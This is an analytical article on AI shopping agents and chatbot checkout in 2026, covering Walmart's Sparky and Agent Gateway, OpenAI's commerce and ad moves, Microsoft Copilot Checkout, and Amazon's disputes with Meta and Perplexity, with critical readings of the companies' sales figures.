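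These figures are run rates, which scale a recent period up to a full year. A week with $58 million in advertising revenue would give a run rate of $3 billion. Cyber Monday week is one of the best of the year for an advertising business, so the $2 billion figure is a better guide to an ordinary month.

OpenAI would have struggled to match either number with commissions. At a 4% commission, it would need $50 billion in annual sales to earn $2 billion a year. Those sales would be two and a half times the combined revenue of the 973 shopping websites that Kaiser and Schulze studied.

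Suppose 1,000 people click on the $12 carpet cleaner and 1.1% of them buy it, the average rate for ChatGPT's visitors in that study. OpenAI would earn a $5.28 commission on the 11 bottles. It would earn the same amount from an advertiser paying just over half a cent per click, even if nobody bought anything.

Some advertisers were unhappy with ChatGPT's ads. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies were complaining about weak results only days before OpenAI announced that the ads had reached $1 billion. Core dna's *ChatGPT Ads and eCommerce* cites a Modern Retail report in which Terence Einhorn, of the measurement company Measured, said that "generally the results have been pretty bad" and put the cost of a click at around six times Google's.

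OpenAI's own evidence is an unnamed online shop whose advertisements brought in three times their cost in sales over 28 days. The shop could still have lost money on them. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, $1 of advertising brings in $3 of sales but only 75 cents to cover that dollar. Repeat customers could make up the difference, but one shop that OpenAI chose to mention is weak evidence of how other shops did.

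Sources also disagree about how many advertisers there are. OpenAI counted tens of thousands in August. Core dna reports that the analytics firm Sensor Tower counted just over 1,400. Sensor Tower has to count from outside OpenAI and may miss small campaigns, but the gap is very wide.

Digiday reported that OpenAI was also developing a way for advertisers to pay only when someone buys. This would be much like the old commission, except that only shops that chose to advertise would pay it.

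### Paying to start the conversation

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced sponsored agents. People who click an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that represents the business, according to *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (Riehl, 2026). At the same time, Shopify merchants in the United States could set up ordinary ChatGPT ads from Shopify's app store.

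For Walmart, this adds a competitor at the point where ChatGPT hands a shopper to Sparky. ChatGPT might recommend Walmart's carpet cleaner, with another shop's advertisement just below the answer. Tapping the recommendation would open Sparky, while tapping the advertisement would open the rival's agent. OpenAI says that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, but the rival could still draw the shopper away if its advertisement were more tempting than the recommendation.

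On 10 November OpenAI added Business Agents, which answer questions about a company's products, and a Business Hub, where companies can correct their prices and stock. The agents were initially available to eligible online businesses in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). A small shop could therefore have an assistant like Sparky without building one, though the assistant wouldn't have Walmart's purchase records.

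Three days later, OpenAI returned to payments. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) described a way for AI agents to pay without seeing the customer's card details, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. The customer approves each purchase with a security check such as Face ID, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*.

The Wallet avoids one of Instant Checkout's problems because shops can accept it through their existing payment systems. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. When OpenAI announced its work with Visa in June, The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* described this as handing fraud and disputes, which OpenAI had struggled with, to a company that specialises in them. Neither company said at the time what merchants would pay. It's also unconfirmed whether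 OpenAI earns anything when someone buys through Sparky.

### Google keeps both options

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol allows both native checkout and retailers' own assistants, and the retailer remains the seller either way. In January 2026 Google wasn't charging merchants for these sales. It could wait to do so because it already sells shopping ads to many of them. Digiday noted that retailers advertising in ChatGPT could largely reuse the product file they send to Google.

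Google has since added to native checkout. In March, the company and Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a standard for proving that a customer authorised an AI agent's purchase. PPC Land saw the standard as a response to people's reluctance to let outside AI systems spend their money.

OpenAI handed the shopping cart back to retailers, whereas Google announced its own, the Universal Cart, in May. Google's cart removes the one-item limit that Danker complained about in ChatGPT, but a customer could still end up with a second cart at Walmart.

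### What did Microsoft compare?

Microsoft launched Copilot Checkout on 8 January 2026, about two months before OpenAI gave up on Instant Checkout, a similar feature. It began in the United States with Urban Outfitters, Anthropologie, Ashley Furniture and sellers on Etsy. Shoppers pay without leaving Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, and the retailer remains the seller. Microsoft Advertising's *Conversations that Convert* (2026) said the company would enrol Shopify merchants automatically unless they opted out, which would avoid the slow recruitment that hurt Instant Checkout.

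The launch post reports that shopping journeys that included Copilot led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes than journeys without it. It also reports that when people intended to shop, journeys with Copilot were 194% more likely to end in a purchase, or nearly three times as likely.

According to a footnote, both numbers come from Microsoft's internal data from August 2025, five months before Copilot Checkout launched, so neither measures that feature. The people in those journeys must have paid somewhere else, probably on shops' own websites. If the numbers show anything about checkout, it's that people can get advice from a chatbot and then buy on a website, which is closer to Walmart's argument than to Microsoft's. PPC Land's *Microsoft launches checkout inside Copilot as AI commerce battle intensifies* also mentions the date.

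It isn't clear that Copilot caused the extra purchases. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare three dresses for a party on Saturday is probably closer to buying than someone idly looking at dresses. Microsoft tried to account for this in the second number by looking at journeys with "shopping intent", but it didn't explain in its post how it judged intent, so the number could include both kinds of shopper.

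The 30-minute limit can also make faster purchases look like additional ones. If Copilot helps a shopper decide in 20 minutes instead of an hour, the purchase falls inside the limit and counts as a gain, although the shop would have made the sale either way. Microsoft found that journeys with Copilot were 33% shorter than traditional searches, according to Axios' *Microsoft turns Copilot chats into a checkout lane* (2026), so faster decisions could account for some of the 53%.

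The post also introduced Brand Agents, AI assistants for shops' own websites. The sleepwear retailer Alexander Del Rossa reported conversion rates more than three times higher in visits that used one. This comparison has the same weakness, because customers who ask an assistant about a product are likely to be more interested in it already.

### Retailers that chose differently

Retailers were wary of Instant Checkout early on. In October 2025 an executive at a large speciality retailer told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout wouldn't be ready until it had live stock information, coupons, loyalty schemes and store collection. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the research firm Circana, worried that shops could become suppliers of interchangeable goods: "Why would I want to give someone else control of my customer base".

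The table shows what several companies had chosen by late March 2026, based on reports by Modern Retail, Axios and OpenAI.

| Company | How it sells through chatbots | Where the shopper pays | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy | Instant Checkout, then a planned ChatGPT app | ChatGPT, during Instant Checkout | Few sales, but useful visits to its site |
| Gap | Native checkout through Google's protocol | Gemini | None |
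| Sephora | ChatGPT app with beauty advice and loyalty rewards | Its own site, with checkout in the app planned | None |
| Target | Product list shared with ChatGPT | Its own checkout | None |
| Lowe's | ChatGPT app with product details and availability | Its own site | Declined to give sales figures |
| Instacart | ChatGPT app for planning groceries | Its own site | A very small share of orders start with AI agents |
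| Expedia | Referrals from AI search | Its own site | "High" conversion rates, without a number |

Etsy's result is the most useful because Etsy offered millions of items through native checkout and still sold little. An Etsy spokesperson wasn't surprised, since buying in ChatGPT was new to most people. Etsy remained open to native checkout and joined Microsoft's version in January. It wanted its own ChatGPT app mainly for more control over how its sellers and their original items appeared.

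Gap offers a better test than Walmart of whether people will buy in a chat, because clothes shoppers often want one particular item and few already have a partly filled Gap cart. But no sales results from Gemini are confirmed.

Target shared its products with ChatGPT, bought some of the first advertisements there, and worked with Google on selling through Gemini. PPC Land reported that Target's Gemini sales started on 11 January, but the date is doubtful because the same article wrongly said Walmart's sales started that day.

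Reports differ on whether shoppers could pay for Instacart orders inside ChatGPT. In mid-March, Shopifreaks described Instacart as the only company whose ChatGPT app supported direct checkout. Two weeks later, Modern Retail wrote that the app sent people to Instacart's website to pay. Modern Retail had spoken to the company, so its account is probably more reliable, unless the app changed in between. Instacart's reason for using its own site, much like Walmart's, was that a grocery order has many items, some will be out of stock, and the customer needs to approve substitutes.

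Lowe's was the most relaxed about results. Chandhu Nair, an executive there, told Modern Retail that people shouldn't expect an immediate rise in sales. Nair wanted Lowe's to be in chatbots in case they became popular with customers later. That's reasonable for a large chain that can afford the experiment, but a small seller might need the sales sooner.

### The case for native checkout

Most of Walmart's complaints about Instant Checkout don't apply to the potter. A customer buying one mug doesn't have a weekly basket of mugs to add it to, and doesn't expect five boxes. The potter also has no membership to recognise and no assistant like Sparky to put inside ChatGPT.

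The potter lacks customers who already trust the shop. Someone who finds it through ChatGPT has probably never heard of it and may not want to create an account or give it a card number. With native checkout, they could use a card already saved with ChatGPT, and the shop would receive only a one-time payment token. That could make buying from the shop feel safer, even if native checkout made Walmart's customers more nervous.

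Chris Jones, the payments consultant who compared OpenAI's 4% fee with card processing costs, told Constantinescu (2026) that the more important question was what kind of buyer the fee paid for. A small pottery shop that sells a $40 mug through ChatGPT owes $1.60, and only after the sale, while a pay-per-click advertisement costs money even if no visitor buys anything. The fee could be a good deal for the shop if the buyer wouldn't have found it otherwise.

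This is a good argument, but it has been little tested. Etsy's sellers are mostly small, but shoppers know Etsy and many have accounts there, so its poor sales don't show whether the argument is right. Independent Shopify shops would have been a much better test, but only 12 to 30 of them took part.

Even if native checkout works well for small shops, it may not bring them many sales soon. The analytics company Northbeam found that AI search accounted for only 0.15% of visits to its clients' websites by the end of 2025, up from 0.01%, according to Marketplace Pulse.

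Meta's withdrawal of checkout from Facebook and Instagram in 2025 is a discouraging precedent, because Meta had an enormous audience and didn't need to persuade anyone to shop through a chatbot. PPC Land saw the withdrawal as another case of checkout on a platform selling less than expected. But Meta said the reason was control, which a large retailer may value more than a small seller does.

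## What happens when shoppers send their own AI agents to Walmart?

Native checkout and embedded assistants both need someone to read the chat and tap a product, but a personal agent doesn't. It is an AI program that does jobs for one user across many websites and apps, so it can find, choose and pay for a carpet cleaner while the user is at work. A user who never sees Sparky also won't see its suggestions for add-ons, such as a brush.

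In September 2026, OpenAI launched always-on agents called Dots, and Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States and Canada. The news agency AFP reported a Sensor Tower estimate that people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by 21 October. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI first offered them only on its more expensive plans, then on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

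In January, Danker said that handing shoppers over to Walmart's own agent would keep the company from "being invisible on the customer's journey", according to Constellation Research. A shopper's own agent that does all the shopping could make Walmart about as invisible as Instant Checkout did. Walmart still chose to work with such agents. On 21 October 2026, it announced a connection for them called the Agent Gateway, a system of permissions called Agent Profiles, and terms that agents must follow.

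### The Agent Gateway

Agents could already shop at Walmart by operating its website in a browser. To buy milk, an agent has to load the page, work out which picture shows the right bottle and find the button. Walmart called this "slow and error-prone" and said agents could get stuck (Rijo, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*).

The Gateway lets an agent exchange data with Walmart's systems without going through web pages. Sunil (2026) noted in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* that it uses the Model Context Protocol, the standard behind ChatGPT's apps. Agents can search, fill a basket, place an order and track the delivery. In ChatGPT, the same standard also lets Walmart open a window for Sparky, which an agent working alone doesn't need.

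The Gateway is currently an invitation-only beta for developers. KSL named ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as assistants that could connect, but it hasn't been confirmed which of them Walmart has let in. Walmart listed "conversational commerce integrations with Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and others" among the places where it already sells. That is the best evidence so far that people can buy from Walmart through Gemini in some form, but it doesn't establish that Sparky is available there.

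The terms apply at both Walmart and Sam's Club. Agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", may not change the payment method, and may use only the information they need for the task. Walmart says it will block agents that break the rules.

The rule about intentions will be hard to enforce because Walmart receives the order but not necessarily the user's instruction to the agent. If an agent orders twelve bottles of ketchup, Walmart can't easily tell whether the agent misread a request for one bottle or the user wants twelve. The payment rule is much easier to enforce because Walmart can prevent agents from changing the card.

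### Agent Profiles

Today, an agent that uses Walmart's website signs in as the customer, so nobody can tell its purchases from the customer's own in the order history. With Agent Profiles, each agent has a separate profile in the customer's account, so someone who uses both Muse and Dots could see what each had bought.

The customer starts in the agent's app. When the agent first shops through the Gateway, Walmart creates a profile for it, and the customer links that profile to their account by signing in to Walmart. The agent then has its own access to the account, so it shouldn't need the customer's password.

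Customers have to approve every order by default. They can instead set a spending limit (Walmart's examples were $50, $100 and $200) and let the agent buy without asking. Walmart may still ask them to confirm orders within the limit, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Customers can withdraw an agent's access or delete its profile at any time. Anyone with a Walmart account will be able to use the feature, with or without a paid membership.

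Agents never see card numbers, so a hacked or dishonest agent can't copy a card and use it at another shop. The agent could still spend too much at Walmart, which the spending limit is meant to prevent.

Walmart also withholds the customer's purchase history from the agent. If a customer usually buys sourdough and a particular brand of milk, Walmart will help the agent find them without sharing the rest of the record. This protection will weaken with use, because an agent that places a household's regular orders will have gathered a good deal of information about it after a few months. The agent still won't have records of what the customer bought in earlier years or buys without it.

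Walmart promised that agents would see the same prices as people, with any offers and fees shown before the purchase. "We price products, not people," it said. That is a broader promise than the one in its Privacy Notice.

*Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) said Agent Profiles were due "sometime in the next month", which meant by about 21 November. On 16 November, *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, still described them as coming soon. It's unconfirmed whether Walmart launched them on time or had done so by early December.

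### Restocking a kitchen for $50

Suppose a customer gives Muse a $50 limit and writes "restock the kitchen". Muse settles on six items. The prices are invented.

| Item | Who narrows the choice | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Sourdough bread | Walmart, from past purchases | $5 |
| Milk | Walmart, from past purchases | $4 |
| Eggs | Walmart, from past purchases | $4 |
| Coffee | Walmart, from past purchases | $13 |
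| Kitchen roll | Walmart, from past purchases | $12 |
| Olive oil, a first purchase | Muse, from search results | $11 |
| Total | | $49 |

The basket is within the limit until Walmart adds $7 for delivery, bringing the total to $56. If the limit includes fees, Muse has to ask the customer or leave something out. Dropping the olive oil would reduce the total to $45.

Rijo pointed out that Walmart hasn't specified whether the limit covers one order, a day or a month. If delivery is free and the limit applies to each order, Muse could spend $49 every week, or $196 in four weeks. A faulty agent could place the same order ten times in an afternoon and spend $490. With a monthly limit, Muse could buy these groceries only once that month before having to ask. Huxiu reported that the agent's permission stops when the money runs out, which suggests a running total, but Rijo, who quotes Walmart's announcement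 at length, found no time period in it.

"Restock the kitchen" is also a harder request for Muse than for Sparky. Sparky can use Walmart's records of when a household last bought coffee and how quickly it gets through a bag. Muse doesn't have those records, so it has to ask what has run out, or guess. Keeping the history from outside agents protects customers' privacy and preserves one of Sparky's few advantages over them.

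The customer might have put milk in their own Walmart basket the day before. Sparky would see it because it shares the customer's basket. Agent Profiles will list an agent's purchases separately, but it isn't clear whether the agent can see or add to the customer's basket. If it can't, the household may get two lots of milk and two deliveries.

### If the agent buys the wrong thing

Customers can use Walmart's returns process when an agent doesn't act as intended, according to EconoTimes. If Muse also orders dishwasher tablets for a household without a dishwasher, that process should work well for the unopened box. It's less useful for food that someone has already put in the fridge, and goods from marketplace sellers have to go back to the seller.

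A customer who can't return the item might dispute the charge with their bank. Huxiu describes an example from the personal finance site Kiplinger in which the dispute fails. Because the customer authorised the agent, the bank may treat the agent's mistake as an authorised purchase. Walmart compared an Agent Profile to adding a cardholder to a credit card, and the comparison also fits here because the main account holder usually has to pay for the extra cardholder's purchases.

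The customer is therefore likely to pay for any mistake that Walmart won't refund. It is unconfirmed whether Meta or OpenAI would compensate a user, or what, if anything, Walmart's agent terms say about liability. Neha Narkhede, a co-founder of the fraud-prevention company Oscilar, argued that agent payments will remain stuck until the industry settles who may authorise them and who is responsible when they go wrong.

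Walmart's May terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *User Must Verify AI Output Before Acting*, require users to "review and verify the Output", but people set a spending limit so that they don't have to check. The clause is older than the agent terms and may not apply to Gateway orders. Still, it would be strange to keep it for a service that makes suggestions, such as a shopper's usual bread, to an agent instead of the shopper.

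### Why Amazon shuts agents out

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September. People who sent Muse to Amazon's site saw a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate its conditions of use. Amazon said that Meta had no permission to send Muse to the site, had refused a request to leave Amazon out, and had built an agent that didn't identify itself while browsing.

The complaint about identification is fair, because a shop can't set rules for software it can't distinguish from a customer, and Walmart's profiles depend on knowing which agent is which. But that problem doesn't explain why Amazon keeps agents out instead of giving them a way to identify themselves. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that few people buy through outside agents, and that the experience isn't good enough yet or more convenient than a shop's own site. That is a reason for Amazon not to hurry, but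 it doesn't justify blocking customers who want to try.

Analysts have a more convincing explanation. Huxiu reports that Greg Buzek, president of the research firm IHL Group, said Muse could collect Amazon's prices and descriptions without showing Amazon who was shopping, what they wanted or why they chose a product. Amazon uses that knowledge to recommend products and sell advertising. It has far more to protect than Walmart because its advertising brought in about $68.6 billion in 2025, more than ten times Walmart's advertising revenue.

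Walmart faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If someone asks Muse about weight-loss drugs and Muse then orders protein powder, Walmart learns who bought the powder but not why. If the shopper used Sparky in ChatGPT instead, Walmart would at least have a chance to ask.

Walmart is also weaker online than Amazon and has more to gain from new places to sell. Huxiu gives the example of someone who gets a meal plan from a fitness app and has an AI buy the week's ingredients. That person may never have thought of opening Walmart's app. John Furner, Walmart's chief executive, said that customers decide how they shop, and that Walmart wants to be available if they choose to use an agent. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) noted that Walmart, unlike Amazon, has no big cloud computing business to consider when it deals with AI companies.

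Amazon's restrictions started well before Muse. By November 2025, it had blocked the software that ChatGPT uses to fetch live web pages and build its search results, according to Modern Retail (2025). Around the same time, Jassy was talking about possible partnerships with outside agents. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData, thinks Amazon could change its mind if agents start influencing a large share of shopping. For now, Amazon is promoting its own AI tools, including Alexa for Shopping, which compares products, tracks prices and can reorder goods automatically.

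### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon has also used the courts to try to keep agents out. Its main target is Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, can shop for users. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers demanded that Perplexity stop using Comet covertly in Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November, alleging that Perplexity had taken steps to "conceal" its agents.

In March 2026, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon while Amazon's case against Perplexity continued, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its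 servers in violation of computer hacking laws.

The court's reasoning depended on its holding that the user, not Perplexity, visits Amazon through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). On this view, Comet is the customer's tool, much like any other browser. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

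Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Some October coverage of Walmart's announcement, including Sunil's, mentioned the March ban but not that it no longer applied.

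Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted in August that the lawsuit would continue without the injunction, and no final judgment is known. The appeals court was judging Amazon's chances on a hacking claim at an early stage, and Amazon might still win on other grounds. Rijo's conclusion that "no statute" lets retailers bar agent traffic is therefore too broad. The ruling also didn't stop Amazon from blocking agents by technical means, as Amazon did with Muse in September.

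If courts keep taking this view, retailers will have more trouble using hacking law to control agents. They will have to rely on technical blocks, which agents may get around, or offer better access to agents that follow their rules. Walmart's Gateway takes the second approach, giving agents that accept its terms a faster connection and help finding the customer's usual items.

### Home Depot's conditions

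Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they're acting for (PYMNTS, *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers*, 2026). In late October, Home Depot was negotiating with Meta over how Muse should do this, while Amazon had objected to Muse partly because it didn't identify itself.

Most retailers seem closer to Walmart and Home Depot than to Amazon. Huxiu cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of retailers and brands in which 42% planned to show their products to any outside agent that met their conditions. Another 32% would accept only particular agents, and 6% would block outside agents. Walmart is between the two larger groups because it wants customers to use the agents they choose, but its beta admits only the developers it invites.

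Plans are easier than preparation, though. PYMNTS found that only 15% of merchants had product data ready for agents to read.

### Danker's "robotic commerce"

Agent Profiles will allow both agentic commerce, in which the customer approves each order, and what Danker called "robotic commerce", in which the human steps back. For example, a customer could set a $50 limit and leave the shopping to the agent. Walmart's decision to require approval by default suggests that it doesn't expect most people to start that way.

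Survey results support that caution. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, only 11% of American consumers would let AI decide what to buy, even for low-risk household goods, while 31% would let it narrow the options. Among people who had recently used AI shopping tools, 54% said they had to recheck all the information and 62% felt it had wasted their time. EMARKETER cites a more encouraging YouGov poll, in which 42% of American adults were at least somewhat likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best price. But no real agent can guarantee that, so Gartner's question is probably the better guide to what people will do.

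Walmart expected agents to be most useful for household goods, because people buy them regularly. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, found that people trust AI recommendations more for practical things such as paper towels and cleaning products than for clothes. Restocking the kitchen may be one of the first jobs people hand over completely to agents, even if few are ready to do so yet.

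Danker expected advertising and the order in which products appear to keep their value when software does the choosing. The mock-shop experiment supports his view on order, but offers less support for his view on advertising. Walmart wrote in 2025 that agents may be less influenced by images meant to stir emotion, and that it would have to rethink its marketing for them.

Agents also complicate how Walmart charges for advertisements. Brands pay for each click, but an agent using the Gateway reads a list of data and has nothing to click. When Muse picks the olive oil, Walmart could charge the maker for appearing near the top of the list or for the sale. It's unconfirmed whether the Gateway will carry paid placements. The companies behind the agents may want a share too. According to PYMNTS, 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on sales that agents make.

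## Has embedding Sparky paid off for Walmart?

Nobody outside Walmart and its partners can tell yet whether embedding Sparky has paid off. Walmart has reported growing use of Sparky and larger orders from the people who use it, but these figures mostly or entirely cover its own app and website. No conversion rate, order count or revenue figure is known for Sparky inside ChatGPT or Gemini, whereas one figure is known for the failed Instant Checkout pilot, the threefold gap in conversion.

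### Sparky's growth, quarter by quarter

Walmart gives figures for Sparky on its earnings calls. The February figures are in Walmart's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and the August figures are in StatementDog's transcript, *沃爾瑪 (WMT) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Press reports cover the other two calls: PYMNTS's *Walmart’s Secret Weapon Is the Boring Old Store* for May and Gelonghui's *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026) for November.

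| Call in 2026 | Months covered | Use of Sparky | Sparky users' orders, compared with other customers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | November to January | Roughly half of app users had tried it | About 35% larger |
| May | February to April | Weekly users more than doubled during the quarter | – |
| August | May to July | 70% more customers than a year earlier | 40% larger |
| November | August to October | US use more than doubled in a year | 40% larger |

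The third column mixes several measures. "Half of app users" includes anyone who has ever tried Sparky, even once. The May figure counts weekly users, and the August figure counts customers. "Use" in November could mean people, conversations or something else.

Weekly users can double without any new customers if existing customers use Sparky more often. For example, if 100 people go from using it one week in four to every other week, the average number of weekly users rises from 25 to 50. This may explain how weekly users doubled in three months while the number of customers rose only 70% in a year.

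The 70% growth is also measured from an unusual quarter. Sparky launched on 6 June 2025, so it was available for only eight weeks of that quarter, which makes the growth look larger. However, many people were probably just trying out a new button in those weeks, which would make the growth look smaller.

Barchart's *Walmart Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* reported in May that shoppers bought more than four times as many units through Sparky as in the previous quarter. This number is more useful because it counts purchases, but Walmart didn't give the starting number. For example, if Sparky had accounted for one item in 200, it would now account for about one in 50. About a month into that quarter, Danker told investors that the vast majority of items still came through the search box.

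Units can also grow much faster than sales when people buy more low-priced items, because ten yoghurts count as ten units and a television counts as one. National CIO Review's *Walmart's AI Strategy Meets the Need for Speed* reported that people first used Sparky mostly for general merchandise, such as electronics and clothes, and later more for food and household supplies.

Walmart also said in May that Sparky's "intelligence and response quality" had improved by 40% that year. This is welcome after Danker admitted in March that Sparky was slow and often gave weak answers, but the figure means little without details of how Walmart measured it.

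### App or chatbot?

The February figures can't include Sparky in ChatGPT, because the quarter ended almost two months before it launched there. The 35% difference in order size therefore comes entirely from Walmart's own services.

The later figures might include some ChatGPT shoppers, but probably not many. The quarter Walmart reported in May included only 38 days of the ChatGPT version, which seems to have been limited to paying subscribers at first. According to Barchart, Walmart described Sparky on the May call as live in its app, on its website and in its stores. Walmart hasn't separated the chatbots from the rest in its August or November figures either.

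Results from Walmart's app may not carry over to ChatGPT, because people who open the app have usually come to shop, while a ChatGPT user may have come with a question about a carpet stain. The shared basket also makes the two hard to compare. If a customer with $90 of groceries in their basket adds a $25 protein supplement through Sparky in ChatGPT, Walmart could record a $115 Sparky order even though only $25 of it came through Sparky.

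On 22 May, the day after the earnings call, Walmart's finance chief, John David Rainey, took questions from Kelly Bania, an analyst at BMO Capital. They discussed online profits, advertising and delivery at length, but neither mentioned Sparky (*Q1 FY '27 Buyside Investor Call*, 2026). Rainey mentioned Danker only to say that the marketplace for outside sellers had become "item number one, two, and three on his priority list". If Sparky were already making a visible difference to Walmart's profits, one of them would probably have mentioned it.

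### Larger orders

David Guggina, who now runs Walmart's American business, told investors in February that when people use Sparky, "it drives them to build bigger baskets". The figures don't establish this, because customers choose whether to use Sparky, and those who do may already have been spending more.

Suppose Walmart has only two kinds of customer. Large shoppers always spend $100 on an order and small shoppers always spend $50, with or without Sparky. Large shoppers happen to like Sparky more:

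| Group | Large shoppers | Small shoppers | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparky users | 62% | 38% | $81 |
| Everyone else | 20% | 80% | $60 |

Sparky users' orders could be 35% larger even if Sparky hasn't increased any of them. If the share of large shoppers among its users then rose to 68%, their average order would become $84 and the difference would grow to 40%. So the increase in this difference between February and August doesn't show that Sparky got better at selling.

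Real customers differ by much more than this. Rainey said in May that people who shop with Walmart both online and in stores spend three times as much as those who only visit stores, and in August that members spend about four times as much as non-members. Both figures seem to describe total spending rather than order size, and a member with free delivery might well place lots of small orders. But if Sparky attracts one of these groups more than another, that could change the average a lot.

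Walmart's comparison may also include orders that Sparky didn't help with. John Furner, the chief executive, described the February figure as a difference between customers who use Sparky and those who don't. Someone who asks Sparky about a missing parcel and then fills a $120 grocery basket through the search box might count as a Sparky customer. In August, Furner narrowed the description to people who use Sparky "for shopping", which is better but still doesn't exclude orders placed without Sparky's help.

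Guggina also said the larger orders showed that Sparky was "helping customers convert with greater confidence". Order size can't show that, because it leaves out everyone who didn't buy. If 100 people talk to Sparky and five place $81 orders, Walmart takes in $405. If 100 others use the search box and ten place $60 orders, it takes in $600.

Sparky may still enlarge some orders. Furner told investors in August about someone who asked it for a week of healthy, high-protein meals. Sparky suggested recipes and offered to add all the ingredients to the basket with one click, which could easily sell more food than having the customer search for each item. It also recognised what the person had recently bought so that they wouldn't buy it again, which helps the customer but makes the order smaller.

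Walmart could find out by hiding the Sparky button from a random selection of app users for a month and comparing the two groups' total spending. It may have done this already, but no result is public.

### Twice as many new customers?

The best published evidence that selling in ChatGPT helps Walmart is Danker's claim that ChatGPT brought it new customers at about twice the rate of search engines. But WIRED published that claim six days before Sparky launched in ChatGPT, so it describes Instant Checkout and ordinary links. Sparky could do worse because it asks first-time customers to open an account.

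"Rate" most likely means the share of arriving shoppers who are new to Walmart. If 20% of 1,000 shoppers from ChatGPT were new, and 10% of 100,000 from search engines, ChatGPT would have twice the rate but bring in 200 new customers, compared with 10,000 from search engines. Danker gave no such figures with the claim.

It's also unclear who counts as a new customer. Danker expected Walmart to already know most people who came from ChatGPT, at least from its stores, so some of the new customers may be new only to its website. They could still be valuable, because Walmart earns much more from people who shop both in stores and online. But these shoppers may have larger families or more money, in which case persuading a store customer to order online wouldn't triple their spending.

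### What is a sale through Sparky worth?

A lower conversion rate can still be more profitable if each order earns more. A simple model of what Walmart earns each time ChatGPT shows one of its products is

return per item shown = conversion rate × (margin + advertising income − fees).

Margin here means the revenue left from an order after the cost of the goods and delivery. The inputs below are invented. Through native checkout, Walmart sells one item at a time and pays OpenAI a fee, while through Sparky it sells slightly larger orders, earns a little from advertising and pays no fee.

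| | Native checkout | Sparky in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Margin per order | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Advertising income per order | $0 | $1.00 |
| Fees per order | $0.80 | $0 |
| Return per order | $9.20 | $16.00 |
| Conversion rate | 1% | 0.575% |
| Return per item shown | 9.2 cents | 9.2 cents |

With these inputs, Sparky would earn as much at a conversion rate of about 0.58% as native checkout does at 1%. If 10,000 people see a Walmart product, native checkout makes $920 from 100 buyers, and Sparky would make the same amount from about 58. At a 1% conversion rate, Sparky would earn 16 cents per item shown.

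Matching native checkout is a low standard, though, because the pilot's other products, which people bought through a link to Walmart's website, sold about three times as well. The link also lets shoppers fill a basket and lets Walmart show them ads. If the link converts at 3% and earns $16 per order, as Sparky does, the return is 48 cents, and Sparky would also need to convert at 3% to match it. Danker's comparison wasn't a fair test of the two checkouts, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, Sparky could easily beat Instant Checkout and do worse than the link Walmart already had.

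Sparky's conversion rate is the most important unknown in the model, but the others matter too.

The invented margins are generous. Bania cited an incremental margin of 12% for Walmart's online business in the United States, meaning each extra $100 of sales adds about $12 of profit. At that rate, an order would have to total about $133 to earn $16. Using the 12% margin makes the amounts at stake much smaller but doesn't change the break-even conversion rate, which depends only on the ratio between $9.20 and $16.

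The 12% already includes advertising. Rainey said Walmart's online business was roughly breaking even when membership fees were counted but advertising and several other newer businesses were not. An extra order is probably more profitable than that average, because Walmart already has the stores and warehouses. But much of the profit in online shopping evidently comes from advertising, which in the model is only one dollar out of 16. If Walmart can't sell advertisements in ChatGPT, a sale there could be worth far less than the same sale in its app.

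Furner was less confident than Danker about advertising. When Gutman asked in February how ads would work in agentic commerce, Furner replied, "I think we're all learning as we go." Sparky's advertising income in ChatGPT and any fee to OpenAI are unknown, so the $1 and the zero in the table are guesses.

Delivery costs can also use up the margin. Rainey told Bania about a customer who ordered 1,500 pool noodles and received them in 1,500 boxes. Larger orders save on delivery only if Walmart packs the items together.

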